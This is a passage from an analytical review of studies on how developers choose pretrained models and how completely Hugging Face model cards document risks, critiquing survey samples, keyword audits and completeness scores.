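Poor documentation and a shortage of staff tied for first, but the top ten scores lie within 0.26 points of each other. With 86 respondents and a typical spread of answers for a five-point scale, each average would have a margin of error of about 0.17. We can say that respondents saw documentation as a serious problem, but not that they saw it as worse than, say, the lack of monitoring systems. Only the trade-off between performance and safety clearly differs from the rest, with 14% of respondents rejecting it as a challenge.

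Gao and colleagues use "poor documentation" to mean that records of safety tests for pretrained models and datasets are incomplete or missing. A related problem, according to one interviewee, was that the public benchmarks often did not cover the subject areas that mattered to a project. Even if an upstream developer published every test result, this person could still lack information about those areas. For example, a hospital would learn little about how a model handles medical notes from its score on general trivia.

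Some of the other challenges would remain even with perfect documentation. One interviewee complained that "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough". Another worked under a rule against any "untrusted third-party library", but nobody had defined "untrusted", so the team sometimes had to decide for itself. A long model card is also of limited use if nobody on the team can interpret it, and a third interviewee pointed out that teams often have no specialist in AI safety.

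### How strong is the evidence of early neglect?

In the abstract of the July 2025 version, Gao and colleagues call developers' practices "often inadequate", especially during preparation and model selection. The survey of 86 people does not support this claim. It included only practices that at least half the interviewees had mentioned, and each of these had come up in at least nine interviews, half of the 18 counted in the earlier version of the paper. This rule excluded the three selection-stage practices, which had five, three and three mentions, and reliance on supplier companies, which had eight.

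This rule is a reasonable way to keep a survey short, but it removed the practices that the main claim is about. No respondent could report whether they read up on a pretrained model before choosing it, so the claim rests on 16 interviews.

A sample of 16 people gives only a rough estimate of how common a practice is. If the 16 had been a random sample of downstream developers, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for 5 out of 16 (31%) would be about 14% to 56%. The real uncertainty is greater, because the researchers recruited people they knew and people they found through Hugging Face, and the interval does not account for any bias this introduced.

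The three practices may also have involved different people. From the counts for each practice, the number of interviewees who did any of this early work could be anywhere from five to 11 of the 16, depending on how many described more than one practice. Five would support a claim of widespread neglect, while 11 would mean that most interviewees had made at least one relevant check.

The survey itself gives a further reason for caution. The researchers did not apply the same cut-off to concerns and challenges, so we can compare how often interviewees raised them with how survey respondents rated them. The two often differ. Only four interviewees brought up poor documentation, but it tied for the highest score among the challenges. Only five brought up pretraining data, but 96% of respondents considered it very or extremely important to check. People in an interview mention what comes to mind,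 and many will agree with a point they would not have raised themselves. If Gao and colleagues had asked respondents whether they read a model's documentation before using it, a large majority might have said yes, though some would have been exaggerating to seem careful.

The evidence is stronger for a more modest claim, that more developers test a model later than study information about it at the start. Fourteen interviewees described testing and only five described studying information about the model, so at least nine described testing without describing that kind of study. For a random sample, the confidence interval for testing would be about 64% to 97%, which does not overlap with the one for studying the model. The interviewers also asked specifically about the selection stage, which gave participants a clear opportunity to describe any checks they made then, so not mentioning a check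 is stronger evidence that they made none than it was in the 2023 interviews.

Those earlier interviews also fit the claim, since none of the 12 participants described a safety check at any stage. However, the two studies are not fully independent, because both recruited largely through Hugging Face and Wenxin Jiang, who led the first, is also an author of the second.

Gao and colleagues defend their method in two main ways. First, they report saturation, since interviews with five additional participants produced no new themes. This is good evidence that they found the main kinds of practice among people like their participants, but it doesn't show how common each practice is. Second, they combined three sources, each of which can compensate for the weaknesses of the others. This works well for concerns, which appear in all three. It works less well for the selection stage, because the survey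 contains no data on selection practices and the incident reports rarely describe what a developer did before release.

It is also unclear what would count as adequate. Gao and colleagues plausibly argue that early checks can prevent later problems, but they did not compare the products of developers who made such checks with the products of those who didn't. Some testing may also have helped developers choose a model. A developer who fine-tunes three candidates, tests them all for harmful output and keeps the safest has assessed risk before making a final choice, but this scheme would probably classify that work as development and testing.

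Some developers who skip a check may have been unable to do it. The advice to examine pretraining data is hard to follow when the upstream developer has released only the weights. Missing documentation may partly explain why 96% thought this important but only three interviewees described examining datasets. The interview counts don't distinguish people who never looked for information from people who looked and found nothing.

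### A checklist and other proposals

Gao and colleagues direct most of their advice at this shortage of information and guidance. They want upstream developers to use model cards or similar templates that cover the sources of pretraining data, test results, intended uses and ways to reduce risks. Developers should update these documents with each new version. The researchers also want downstream developers to spend more time on risks before they start building. For example, they suggest a technique from AI ethics in which people write the abstract of an imaginary research paper to help them think about possible consequences.

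Their most concrete proposal is for researchers and policymakers to produce and keep updating a checklist of what to do about each type of failure at each stage of development. They think small companies and open-source projects would benefit most. A participant from a large company had to encrypt datasets before transferring them because company policy required it. One from a small team described only a verbal agreement not to take devices containing sensitive data out of the office. A checklist would give the small team some of what the large company's policies already provide.

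Safety engineers have long objected to relying on checklists. A checklist contains only the dangers its writers thought of, and someone can tick every box without thinking about the system at hand. For instance, the developer of the speech-recognition software might tick "tested on different groups of users" after comparing boys with girls, and never discover the problem with rural accents. In fields such as aviation and chemical processing, safety engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they identify the harms a particular system could cause and how each might come about. They may then write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a specific use.

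Gao and colleagues accept that a checklist can't guarantee safety or replace a hazard analysis. They defend it as a "transitional tool" for teams that have no formal safety practices and lack the resources to introduce them. A team that would otherwise do nothing is probably better off with a checklist, so long as it doesn't mistake a completed one for proof of safety. But developers may not use one. Earlier research found that downstream developers could not easily put an existing list, the Deon Ethics Checklist, into practice. A checklist would also take time to complete, and the survey respondents were already short of staff.

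A checklist would also be more useful for some items than for others. A developer can find out in minutes whether a model file uses a safe format or what licence it carries. But if the upstream developer has not said whether the pretraining data contained personal information, the answer has to be "unknown". Recording that answer would still be useful, because a team that has to write "unknown" ten times may choose a different model.

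Gao and colleagues also suggest that policymakers create certificates with several levels, based on automated tests or on the checklist itself. They base the idea on a set of standards for ordinary software security, which has seven levels of assurance, from basic functional testing to a mathematically verified design. A downstream developer could then look for a certificate instead of interpreting test results. Certificates would mainly help with general-purpose software. The researchers caution that their findings may not apply to safety-critical systems, which usually face much stricter rules.

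On documentation, they doubt that companies with proprietary models will become fully transparent any time soon. They think it is more realistic to require the makers of AI applications to publish an AI bill of materials. Customers would then know which pretrained model an application uses, which Cursor's customers did not learn at first. They would still not know what was in the pretraining data unless the upstream developer had already disclosed it.

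## A survey of model publishers and model users

Most of the evidence so far comes from people describing how they choose and use models. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier et al., 2026) reports a survey that asked matching questions of 50 people who publish language models on Hugging Face and 95 people who use Hugging Face models in software on GitHub. Sixteen questions were worded identically in both questionnaires.

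### Who took part

The researchers started with the 505,277 language models active on Hugging Face in December 2025. These had 90,351 contributors, of whom 5,981 had a public email address on a linked GitHub profile. To find model users, the researchers searched GitHub for applications whose code loads a Hugging Face model. They found 169,314 applications with 87,332 contributors and 20,787 public email addresses.

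The researchers sent survey invitations in two rounds in April and May 2026. In the first round they picked people at random, and 35 of 592 publishers and 31 of 646 users replied. In the second they wrote only to people who had contributed to a repository in the previous six months, and 15 of 105 publishers and 64 of 1,192 users replied. The overall response rate was 7.2% for publishers and 5.2% for users. Nearly half the recipients never opened the email.

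The low response rate could have biased the results, since nobody knows whether the people who replied resemble those who didn't. The need for a public email address may have skewed the sample more. Large companies usually publish through an organisation's account, so the people behind the most widely used models may be largely missing. Nearly two-thirds of the publishers release between one and five models a year, and 60% called themselves model integrators, which suggests that they also build on other people's models.

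The researchers used chi-squared tests to check whether publishers and users really differed. Such a test estimates how often a gap at least as large as the observed one would appear if the two groups held the same views. Running 20 tests at the usual 5% threshold would produce about one false alarm on average, so the researchers applied a stricter standard to questions that allowed several answers. No test can correct for an unrepresentative sample. Even with a random sample, a figure of 30% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points for users and 13 for publishers.

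### What each group looks for

Respondents rated how important ten kinds of information were for choosing a model, on a five-point scale from "not important" to "critical". The table shows how many chose "critical" for each.

| Information | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 51.2% | 40.3% |
| Base model disclosure | 48.8% | 25.0% |
| Licence | 48.8% | 34.7% |
| Documentation | 47.5% | 37.5% |
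| Task label | 31.7% | 19.4% |
| Benchmark results | 22.0% | 26.4% |
| Download figures | 22.0% | 13.9% |
| Example code | 9.8% | 22.2% |
| Known organisation | 9.8% | 12.5% |
| Likes or other popularity signals | 2.4% | 8.3% |

Model size ranked first for both publishers and users, presumably because it determines what hardware a model needs and how much it costs to run. Documentation ranked second for users. For publishers, base model disclosure and the licence tied for second, but only about 41 publishers answered this question, so their top four factors differ by only one or two responses.

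Publishers and users differ more on base models, with about half of publishers and a quarter of users calling disclosure critical. A chi-squared test of this difference gives a p-value of about 0.01. That would not be significant after correcting for comparisons across ten kinds of information, so the difference is suggestive at best.

None of the ten items covers safety tests, bias or training data. Respondents who cared about these could show that only indirectly, for example by rating documentation highly.

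### What each group fears

Respondents also picked their three main worries from a list of 11 about reusing a model. They had to prioritize, unlike people in Gao and colleagues' survey, who could call every concern very important.

| Risk | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Performance that does not match claims | 32.0% | 42.1% |
| Hidden biases in output | 32.0% | 20.0% |
| Contaminated or otherwise faulty training data | 32.0% | 20.0% |
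| Results that others can't reproduce | 28.0% | 25.3% |
| Security flaws in weights or code | 22.0% | 18.9% |
| Dependence on an unmaintained upstream model | 22.0% | 9.5% |
| Incomplete or unclear documentation | 18.0% | 31.6% |
| Hidden upstream models | 16.0% | 6.3% |
| Breach of a licence | 14.0% | 23.2% |
| Unknown origin of datasets | 12.0% | 9.5% |
| Unexpectedly high computing costs | 10.0% | 15.8% |

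When users had to choose, a fifth picked hidden bias and twice as many picked disappointing performance. In their written answers, publishers mostly described models that would not run on their hardware or software, while users described missing documentation and models that performed worse than their publishers claimed.

People raise bias even less often when nobody prompts them. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) read 662 discussion threads about 38 popular Hugging Face models for *When Models Meet Users*. Only four threads concerned bias or content moderation, compared with 72 about documentation and tutorials and 137 about licences and model access. If a fifth of users actively looked for bias, there would probably be more than four threads about it, although users post mainly to get help, and someone who finds a model biased may stop using it without posting.

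### Missing and misplaced information

Only 22% of the publishers said they fully document at least 81% of their models, and 46% said they do so for 40% or fewer. Time pressure was the main reason, and 64% of those who answered said it always or often stopped them. Respondents also blamed the technical difficulty of recording every detail (38%) and the lack of a clear standard for what to include (28%).

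Secrecy seemed to matter much less. About 13% said proprietary datasets often or always held them back, and the same share cited competition. Gao and colleagues expected companies with proprietary models to resist transparency. They may still be right, since few publishers in this survey seem to be such companies.

Another 28% of publishers said that low demand often or always kept them from documenting fully, although users ranked documentation second among their criteria. Registry data also suggest that publishers underestimate demand. *Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied 66,909 Hugging Face models and compared the top 10% by downloads with the bottom 80%. The median model card had 451 words in the top group and 234 in the bottom group. The groups overlap a great deal, and a random model from the top group would have a longer card than a random model from the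 bottom group about 65% of the time. Longer cards also may not cause popularity, because a publisher with more staff can write more and attract more users.

Ajibode and colleagues also asked publishers where they put 20 kinds of information and users where they expect to find them. The two groups' answers differed significantly for 16 of the 20. For example, 67.5% of publishers describe their training settings in a README, a text file that introduces a repository, but 42% of users expect to find them in a configuration file. The researchers conclude that information is often misplaced rather than missing.

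In risk assessment, it is useful to distinguish missing information from information documented outside structured fields. Suppose a bank screens models with software that reads only configuration files and other structured fields. If a publisher has described a known weakness in a paragraph of the README, the software will record it as absent. The publisher could fix this by moving the information into a structured field, without running new tests.

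However, the count of 16 probably overstates the problem. The researchers treated READMEs and model cards as separate places, and reported a mismatch because 65% of publishers put test results in the README while 38% of users expect them in the model card. But Hugging Face stores each model card in a file called README.md, as Wu and colleagues explain, so many of these people may have meant the same document. Others may have been thinking of a README on GitHub. The mismatch over training settings is more convincing because a configuration file is separate from the README.

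The researchers also didn't inspect any repositories to count how much documentation was missing and how much was just in an unexpected place. Most publishers admit that they leave some of their models partly undocumented, so a good deal must be missing altogether.

### How users cope

Users said that when they can't find the information they need, they search other sites, run small tests, ask other people, or switch to another model. Many do more than one of these. One user checks the model's GitHub repository and community discussions, then measures memory use and delays in small experiments, and may "switch to a better-documented alternative". Another will use a poorly documented model only for experiments. A third asks AI assistants or people on Discord and Reddit as a last resort.

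Developers can learn little about a model's training data from small tests, and strangers they ask on Discord probably don't know what it contained. If the documentation doesn't describe the data, switching to a model from another publisher may be the only effective response, if that publisher has disclosed more.

Replacing a model that is already in use can be slow. DoorDash, the food delivery company, told US congressional investigators that it would need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). It could drop most of its other Chinese models almost immediately.

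Despite the gaps, only 8.6% of the users who answered said selecting a model was hard, while 40% found it easy and the rest were neutral. Ajibode and colleagues say that those who found it easy had developed good workarounds and did not find the documentation adequate. But their published figures don't link users' answers about ease of selection to their answers about documentation. Some of these users may have had simple needs, or may have felt confident because they never looked for the missing information.

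### Tracing and checking base models

About three in ten respondents had traced a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent (27.9% of publishers and 31.4% of users). Both groups mentioned legal compliance as a reason, and users also wanted to learn about biased data and assess reliability. Only about 14% of each group used lineage tools, which they described as unreliable.

The most common obstacles were information scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and research papers (54% of publishers and 42% of users) and undocumented base models (40% and 45%). Over a third of publishers and about a quarter of users also had trouble making sense of models that several people had adapted in turn. One publisher complained that "we often don't even know what is in the base models".

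Ajibode and colleagues attribute the low rate of tracing to poor documentation, not lack of interest. Poor documentation does hinder tracing, but their results suggest that interest is also limited. Only 6% of users put hidden upstream models among their three main worries, and three-quarters did not consider base model disclosure critical.

Another question asked how people verify the base model they work with. They could give more than one answer.

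| Method | Publishers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Tags, model cards and other platform information | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Academic publications | 56.0% | 34.7% |
| The organisation's reputation | 48.0% | 24.2% |
| Manual audit or inspection of the weights | 24.0% | 14.7% |

Most of these checks involve reading what someone else has written or trusting the model's publisher. Only one in seven users examines the model directly, and 11.6% do no verification. Direct inspection takes skill and time. Technical methods can recover a model's lineage, but few respondents seem to use them.

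The researchers also asked what people do if they suspect that a parent model has a bias or security flaw. Both groups mainly test how their own model or application behaves. One publisher answered, "run targeted evaluations on my model". Such tests can show whether a known flaw has survived, but only if the developer learns of the flaw. A developer who doesn't know which model the parent was built from won't recognise that a warning about that model matters to them.

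### The rules each group would accept

Most publishers (80%) and users (61%) said that governance measures matter when they decide whether to reuse a model. These measures are rules, processes and tools that improve traceability and accountability. Publishers favoured standard names for models, version numbers that show what has changed, and a diagram showing which model came from which, while users favoured a compulsory model card template and a requirement to disclose parent models, followed by standard names.

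The measures publishers chose would help them keep track of their own releases. One publisher hoped that clear names would let them "stop bugging my coworkers" about where the latest weights were. The measures users wanted most would give publishers more writing to do, and publishers already say they lack time. One user argued that a compulsory template would be a small step because Hugging Face already has a model card format. It may be a small step for Hugging Face, but publishers would still have to fill in the template, and some would probably do so carelessly.

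Both groups expected the most resistance to the same three measures:

- Mandatory use of SPDX 3.0's AI profile, a standard format for an AI bill of materials (60% of publishers and 35% of users).
- A rule that all versions of a model must share one repository (42% and 26%). This would contradict Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist*, which recommends separate repositories for different weights.
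- Tools that generate an AI bill of materials automatically (32% and 20%).

No publisher named these generators as an improvement. One publisher compared tracking every data source and library in a complex model to counting "every grain of sand on a beach". A user objected that such tools produce invented or incomplete entries because they have no access to the model's internals. Ajibode and colleagues argue that generating the document is easy and that the obstacle is collecting information about parent models.

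Two US House committees nonetheless recommended an AI bill of materials in November 2026, according to *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). If publishers have to produce one without better records from upstream, they may have to leave many fields blank.

### Do popularity and reputation matter?

The survey appears to conflict with earlier interviews. Jiang and colleagues' participants relied on popularity and trusted large companies, and half of the people Gao and colleagues interviewed relied on their suppliers' good practice. In the survey, likes came last among the selection criteria for both publishers and users, and a known organisation placed only slightly higher. Yet 48% of the publishers and 24% of the users rely on reputation to verify a base model.

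Much of this conflict probably comes from how the survey asked about popularity. It listed "likes" or popularity signals, which came last, separately from download figures. Among publishers, 22% called downloads critical, the same share as for benchmark results. At least some of the earlier interviewees who praised popular models were thinking of downloads.

"Critical" is also a strong rating. A model from an unknown publisher will still run, unlike one that is too large for the developer's hardware. The gap narrows if we count the milder ratings as well. Users gave "known organisation" about two-thirds as many points in total as documentation.

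People may also use popularity without thinking of it as a criterion. Hugging Face lets users sort search results by downloads or likes. A developer who looks only at the first page of results sorted this way, then picks the model with the right size and the clearest instructions, could honestly say that popularity was not critical, even though the sorting had already excluded less popular models.

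Verifying a base model means checking whether a model the developer already has is what its publisher claims. Without a technical inspection, the developer may have little evidence apart from who published it. The same person can therefore consider reputation unimportant when choosing a model and still depend on it when verifying one.

Attitudes may also have changed between the interviews and the 2026 survey, since users have had reasons to become more sceptical. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025) found that a model for detecting sentiment in German text ranked 12th by downloads but 266th by performance on one of the paper's easier tests, and advised against choosing on popularity alone. But nobody has put the same question to comparable groups in different years, so we have no direct evidence of a change.

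Developers' actual choices still cluster around well-known model families. Hugging Face counted more than 151,000 derivatives of Qwen, the Chinese company Alibaba's model family, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*. In the first seven months of 2026, developers added roughly 180 to 210 derivatives a day. Reputation could explain Qwen's popularity, but so could performance, price or the wide choice of sizes.

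Registry data don't settle the matter either. Wu and colleagues trained a program to predict which models were popular, and card length was the most useful predictor. Model size came second for downloads and third for likes. This fits what people told Ajibode and colleagues. However, none of the 31 features that Wu and colleagues recorded measured how well known a publisher was. If famous publishers write longer cards and would attract downloads anyway, fame explains some of the apparent effect of documentation.

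### How organisations choose open-weight models

Studies of companies provide better evidence because they describe choices that had commercial consequences. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) examined 20 teams that had deployed AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Seventeen of the teams used closed models, whose weights are not public. Teams typically tried the most powerful models available and kept whichever did best on their own task. The other three teams used open-weight models, which anyone can download, because running costs were high or rules barred them from sharing sensitive data.

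The ten criteria in Ajibode and colleagues' survey did not include a developer's own test results. Respondents who choose mainly by testing could not say so, and may have rated the listed criteria lower as a result. Developers can also combine reputation with testing. At least ten of the 20 teams used models from Anthropic or OpenAI, so a team could start with a few well-known publishers and use its own tests to choose between them.

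By 2026, cost was a powerful reason to consider open-weight models. The gross margin of Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, fell from about 50% to minus 50% because of what it paid for models. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the margin turned positive after Harvey built a model on Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.

The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker, Anysphere. They concluded that companies adopt Chinese open-weight models because they are inexpensive, perform well and can be customised. The committees' Republican chairs wanted to make the case for American alternatives, but the companies' behaviour fits this conclusion. DoorDash had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers, which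 suggests that it was comparing models rather than relying on one trusted brand. Airbnb's chief executive called Qwen "fast and cheap", according to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

A test at Airbnb also shows why a model's size can matter more than how well known it is. Gibson and Elmalaha describe a model that screens content for breaches of the company's pricing policy and must return a score within 200 milliseconds (*Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*). They compared several models on 10,000 examples of this task, and a small open-weight model fine-tuned by Airbnb matched the quality of leading closed models at about 1% of the cost.

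People don't always choose the cheapest model, however. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of usage on the model-access service OpenRouter, found only a weak relationship between a model's price and how much people used it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) cites research in which closed models accounted for 80% of usage even though open ones cost a sixth as much to deploy. Frank Nagle, a researcher quoted by MIT Sloan, says companies are reluctant to switch partly because of the costs of switching and partly because of misconceptions.

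A maker's identity can also put companies off. Kaur of the software company Tanium told IT Brew that Chinese open-weight models "tend to perform better" but was unsure about providing them to customers. Nowlan of SmartBear, another software company, warned that models can carry their creators' biases but was not very worried about this for technical tasks. Asking whether a "known organisation" matters would miss this kind of judgment, since Chinese makers such as Alibaba and DeepSeek are very well known.

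The evidence suggests that popularity and reputation influence which models developers consider and how closely they check them, but that developers usually make the final choice based on size, cost and their own tests. To confirm this, researchers would need to study search logs from Hugging Face or watch developers as they choose.

If this is right, developers who rate reputation low as a selection criterion haven't necessarily replaced trust with safety checks. The teams in *Measuring Agents in Production* tested mainly whether an agent did its job, and those interviewed put quality and correctness ahead of security. A team can run such tests thoroughly and still trust the training data without checking its contents.

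## Measurements of what model cards disclose

Most publishers in Ajibode and colleagues' survey admitted to leaving some models partly undocumented. Other researchers have checked model cards directly and found information about risk for 2% to 75% of models, depending on which models they included and what they counted as risk information.

### Four audits

*Responsible AI in the OSS* (Chakraborti, Prestoza and colleagues, 2025) covered the most models. The researchers started with the 700,072 repositories on Hugging Face on 15 June 2024, dropped those with restricted access, and kept the 456,545 that looked ready to use, for example because they were labeled for a specific task. They then used a Hugging Face tool that checks whether publishers have filled in certain sections of a card. Some software creates cards automatically with placeholders such as "More information needed" under the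 standard headings, so the researchers removed these before counting. They found evaluation information for 15.9% of the models and information about risks, biases or limitations for 2.2%, counting models with no card as having neither.

Removing the placeholders greatly reduced the amount of risk documentation found. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards characterizes documentation practice in AI* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) had reported much more, and the gap remained when Chakraborti and colleagues excluded models without cards to make the comparison fair.

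*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers only the 500 most downloaded models on 11 January 2026. All but two had a card, and 376 (75.2%) had what the researchers call "safety-specific fields". The researchers searched the cards for words in 12 risk categories, based on guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. They describe no other test, so a card was presumably counted if it contained at least one of these words. They found a licence for 85% of the models, but an acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses, for only 21.2%.

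Erfan and colleagues examined the 97,940 models in their 2026 snapshot that had more than 100 downloads. They used a program from OWASP, a software security non-profit, to build an AI bill of materials from each model's public page. The program filled in the safety risk assessment field for 9.76% of the models and the technical limitations field for 16.74%.

In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) audited the fewest cards but examined their text most closely. They graded each topic in 100 Hugging Face cards, for various kinds of model, as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture, computing needs and performance. About 65% covered safety evaluation and about 60% covered bias, but often superficially.

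| Audit | Data from | Models | What counted as risk information | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chakraborti and colleagues | June 2024 | 456,545 usable models | Any text except placeholders in the risks section | 2.2% |
| Erfan and colleagues | 2026 | 97,940 with more than 100 downloads | A safety risk field that a program could fill in | 9.8% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 2025 | 100 of various kinds | Any mention of safety evaluation | About 65% |
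| Chae and colleagues | January 2026 | 500 most downloaded | Apparently, at least one word from a list | 75.2% |

### Why 2%, 10% and 75% can all be right

The difference comes partly from which models each study sampled. Individuals uploaded about 88% of the models that Chakraborti and colleagues counted, and few of those models had many users. The 376 popular models with safety words would make up less than 0.1% of that sample, so the 2.2% figure would barely change even if all of them had thorough safety reports. Similarly, the 9,555 models with a filled safety field are a tenth of Erfan and colleagues' sample, but only 0.3% of the 2.9 million models in the snapshot it came from.

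The results for the top 500 are therefore more useful to a developer choosing between a few famous models, while the registry-wide figure is a better guide for someone considering an obscure fine-tune for their task.

The rest of the difference comes from what each team accepted as documentation. Chae and colleagues' word list is very broad. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, it includes every word that begins with "capabilit", so a publisher who mentions a model's "reasoning capabilities" would appear to have addressed those risks. This category was the second most common, with 256 models. The most common was information security, with 288 models, and its word list includes "capabilities" and "availability".

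An earlier study, *Documenting Ethical Considerations in Open Source AI Models* (Gao, Zahedi and colleagues, 2024), measured how often this kind of search returns false matches. The researchers searched popular Hugging Face cards for words related to ethics, read 243 of the cards that matched, and found nothing about ethics in 88 of them (36.2%). Some publishers had used "bias" as a statistical term, and others had mentioned a "private" dataset. If the same error rate applied to the 376 cards with safety words, the true share would be 48% instead of 75%. This is only an illustration, because the two teams searched for different words.

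Even a correct keyword match may be of no use to a developer. Suppose a company wants to fine-tune a model for a story-writing app for teenagers, and the model's card includes a warning that the model "may generate harmful content", including violent or hateful text. A keyword search would count this as disclosure because "violent" and "hateful" are on the list. Chakraborti and colleagues would also count it if it were in the risks section, since they did not judge whether the information was adequate. But the warning applies to almost any language model. The company can't tell from it how often the model produces such text, what kinds of request lead to it, or whether another model would be safer.

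A more useful card might report that the model refused 95% of 400 direct requests for self-harm instructions, but only 60% when the user presented the request as part of a story. It might add that human reviewers graded the answers and that the test was only in English. The company would then know that the model is worse at refusing these requests in stories, which are what the app is for. It could choose another model, or add a filter and repeat the test after fine-tuning. It would also know to test other languages itself.

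Mamirov and colleagues separated vague warnings from results like these, which none of the three larger audits did. They found that publishers often mentioned safety evaluation, bias and limitations but rarely described them in depth. In 2024, Gao and colleagues had found much the same in popular models' cards, which outlined most risks only briefly and gave few practical suggestions for reducing them.

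Publishers may put details missing from a model card in a technical report or blog post. Mamirov and colleagues therefore built a system that searches public sources for documentation and uses three language models to grade what it finds. They ran it on 50 models, including closed ones. Each model could earn up to four points per topic, so the 50 models could earn 200 points on each topic. They lost 148 points on deceptive behaviour, 124 on invented facts and 116 on child safety. These other sources don't seem to fill the gaps in model cards, although the system may have missed documents or misjudged them.

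### What an automatic count misses

Keyword searches tend to overcount disclosures, but the program that Erfan and colleagues used probably misses some. It filled in the "intended use" field for none of the 97,940 models, even though some publishers did describe one. Wu and colleagues point out that the card for Stable Diffusion v1-4, a well-known image generator, has sections on intended use, misuse and limitations. They also found text about intended use, limitations, risks or misuse in 12 of 18 popular cards.

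Inconsistent headings are one likely cause. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in the documents they read, including 97 for information about how to use a model. A program that looks for "Intended use" may miss the same information under another heading. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the program's extraction method may affect which fields it fills in. The 9.76% therefore fairly measures how much safety information this program can retrieve, but probably underestimates how much publishers wrote.

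The program can also make documentation look better than it is. It filled in a description for nearly every model, but Erfan and colleagues found that only 211 descriptions (0.22%) contained anything meaningful. It also gives each bill of materials a completeness score out of 100, calculated like this:

$$\text{Score} = P \times \sum_{i=1}^{5} \frac{\text{fields present}_i}{\text{total fields}_i} \times W_i$$

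Each of the five field categories has a weight, W. Required fields, metadata, and basic model information are worth 20 points each, model card content is worth 30, and links are worth 10. P is a penalty for missing important fields.

The average score was 54.3, but every model got the full 20 points for required fields, which include the name of the file format and a serial number. The average model earned only about 6 of the 30 points for model card content. A model can therefore score above 50 without giving any information about risk. The published figures imply that at least 48% of the models scored that high with both the safety and the limitations fields empty. Downstream developers who set a minimum score for pretrained models would do better to require particular fields.

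### The claim that 96% of models have a faulty record

In their review of earlier research, Liu and colleagues cite a finding that 96% of 1.82 million models have at least one missing or incorrect "critical metadata field". They attribute this finding to *A First Look at Model Supply Chain*, a 2026 paper by Chen, Chen and colleagues, but do not list the fields that count as critical.

The choice of fields matters a great deal, because a model needs only one fault to be included. Suppose there were ten critical fields and publishers filled in each one correctly for 73% of models, independently of the others. The share of models with at least one fault would be:

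$$1 - 0.73^{10} \approx 0.96$$

The 96% figure could therefore describe a registry in which most fields are correct, or one in which a single field is nearly always empty. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that publishers had declared training datasets in the metadata of only 7.1% of 1.92 million models. If datasets are on the critical list, that field alone would account for almost all of the 96%.

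*AI Supply Chain Galaxy* (2026) examined 908,449 models with a known parent or derivative and flagged 50.6% for missing or unknown licence information.

The 96% figure is good evidence that flawless documentation is rare, but it doesn't show that 96% of models are unsafe or that their documentation is useless. A missing dataset entry may be a serious obstacle for a hospital worried about patient records in the training data, but it matters less to a hobbyist sorting holiday photographs. One advantage of the figure is that it covers incorrect information as well as missing information, while the four audits mostly checked whether information was present.

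### Has documentation improved?

Older audits give a rough baseline. *How do Hugging Face Models Document Datasets, Bias, and Licenses?* (Pepe, Nardone and colleagues, 2024) analysed 159,000 models. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, 14% disclosed their training datasets, 18% had information about bias and 32% had a licence. Liu and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Bhat and colleagues, in which fewer than 10% of models had ethical information.

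There is little sign of progress across the registry as a whole. The analyst firm RedMonk (2026) found that almost 70% of all Hugging Face models still had no licence. The 7.1% of models with declared datasets is half the earlier figure, though the two studies may have looked for these declarations in different places. The number of documented models has still risen because the registry has grown so much. RedMonk counted almost a million models with a licence, several times the total number that Pepe and colleagues examined.

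We can't say whether risk documentation has improved. The earlier figure of 18% for bias is far higher than the 2.2% that Chakraborti and colleagues found, even though their category was broader. This suggests that the definitions differ too much to show a trend.

### High scorers on a leaderboard

Chakraborti and colleagues also asked whether publishers who evaluate their models are more open about risks. They limited this analysis to the 7,092 models with a known size and public training data so that they could control for other differences. The odds of risk documentation (the number of models with it divided by the number without) were about 2.5 times as high when the publisher reported an evaluation. A plausible explanation is that someone who tests a model carefully is more likely to find something to warn about.

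Models for two sensitive fields, medicine and finance, did not differ significantly from other models in how well they were documented, after adjustment for other factors. A hospital therefore can't assume that a publisher who trained a model on medical data took extra care to describe its risks.

Of these models, 789 had entered the first edition of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face ran from May 2023 to June 2024. It ranked language models by their average score on six tests, which covered areas such as school science, mathematics and common sense. Only 8.7% of the 789 models had risk documentation, and models with higher scores were less likely to have it. An increase of one standard deviation in the average score was associated with 53.4% lower odds of having risk documentation. For a model with an 8.7% chance of having it, the chance would fall to about 4.3%.

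Chakraborti and colleagues suggest that competition for rank draws attention away from risks. A developer who enters many slightly different versions of a model has a strong reason to improve the score but little reason to write about limitations, since doing so does not raise the score. The researchers adjusted for factors including the number of entries, model size and team size, but could not rule out every other explanation. For example, hobbyists who care mainly about rankings may write short cards whether or not they are competing.

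The result is also less certain than its p-value of 0.001 suggests. Only about 69 of the 789 models (8.7%) had any risk information, and the analysis used 24 variables to explain which ones did. That is fewer than three cases per variable, and a common rule of thumb calls for about ten. I think the direction of the effect is plausible, but its estimated size could be well off, so I would treat the 53.4% figure as very rough.

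### Do popular models have better documentation?

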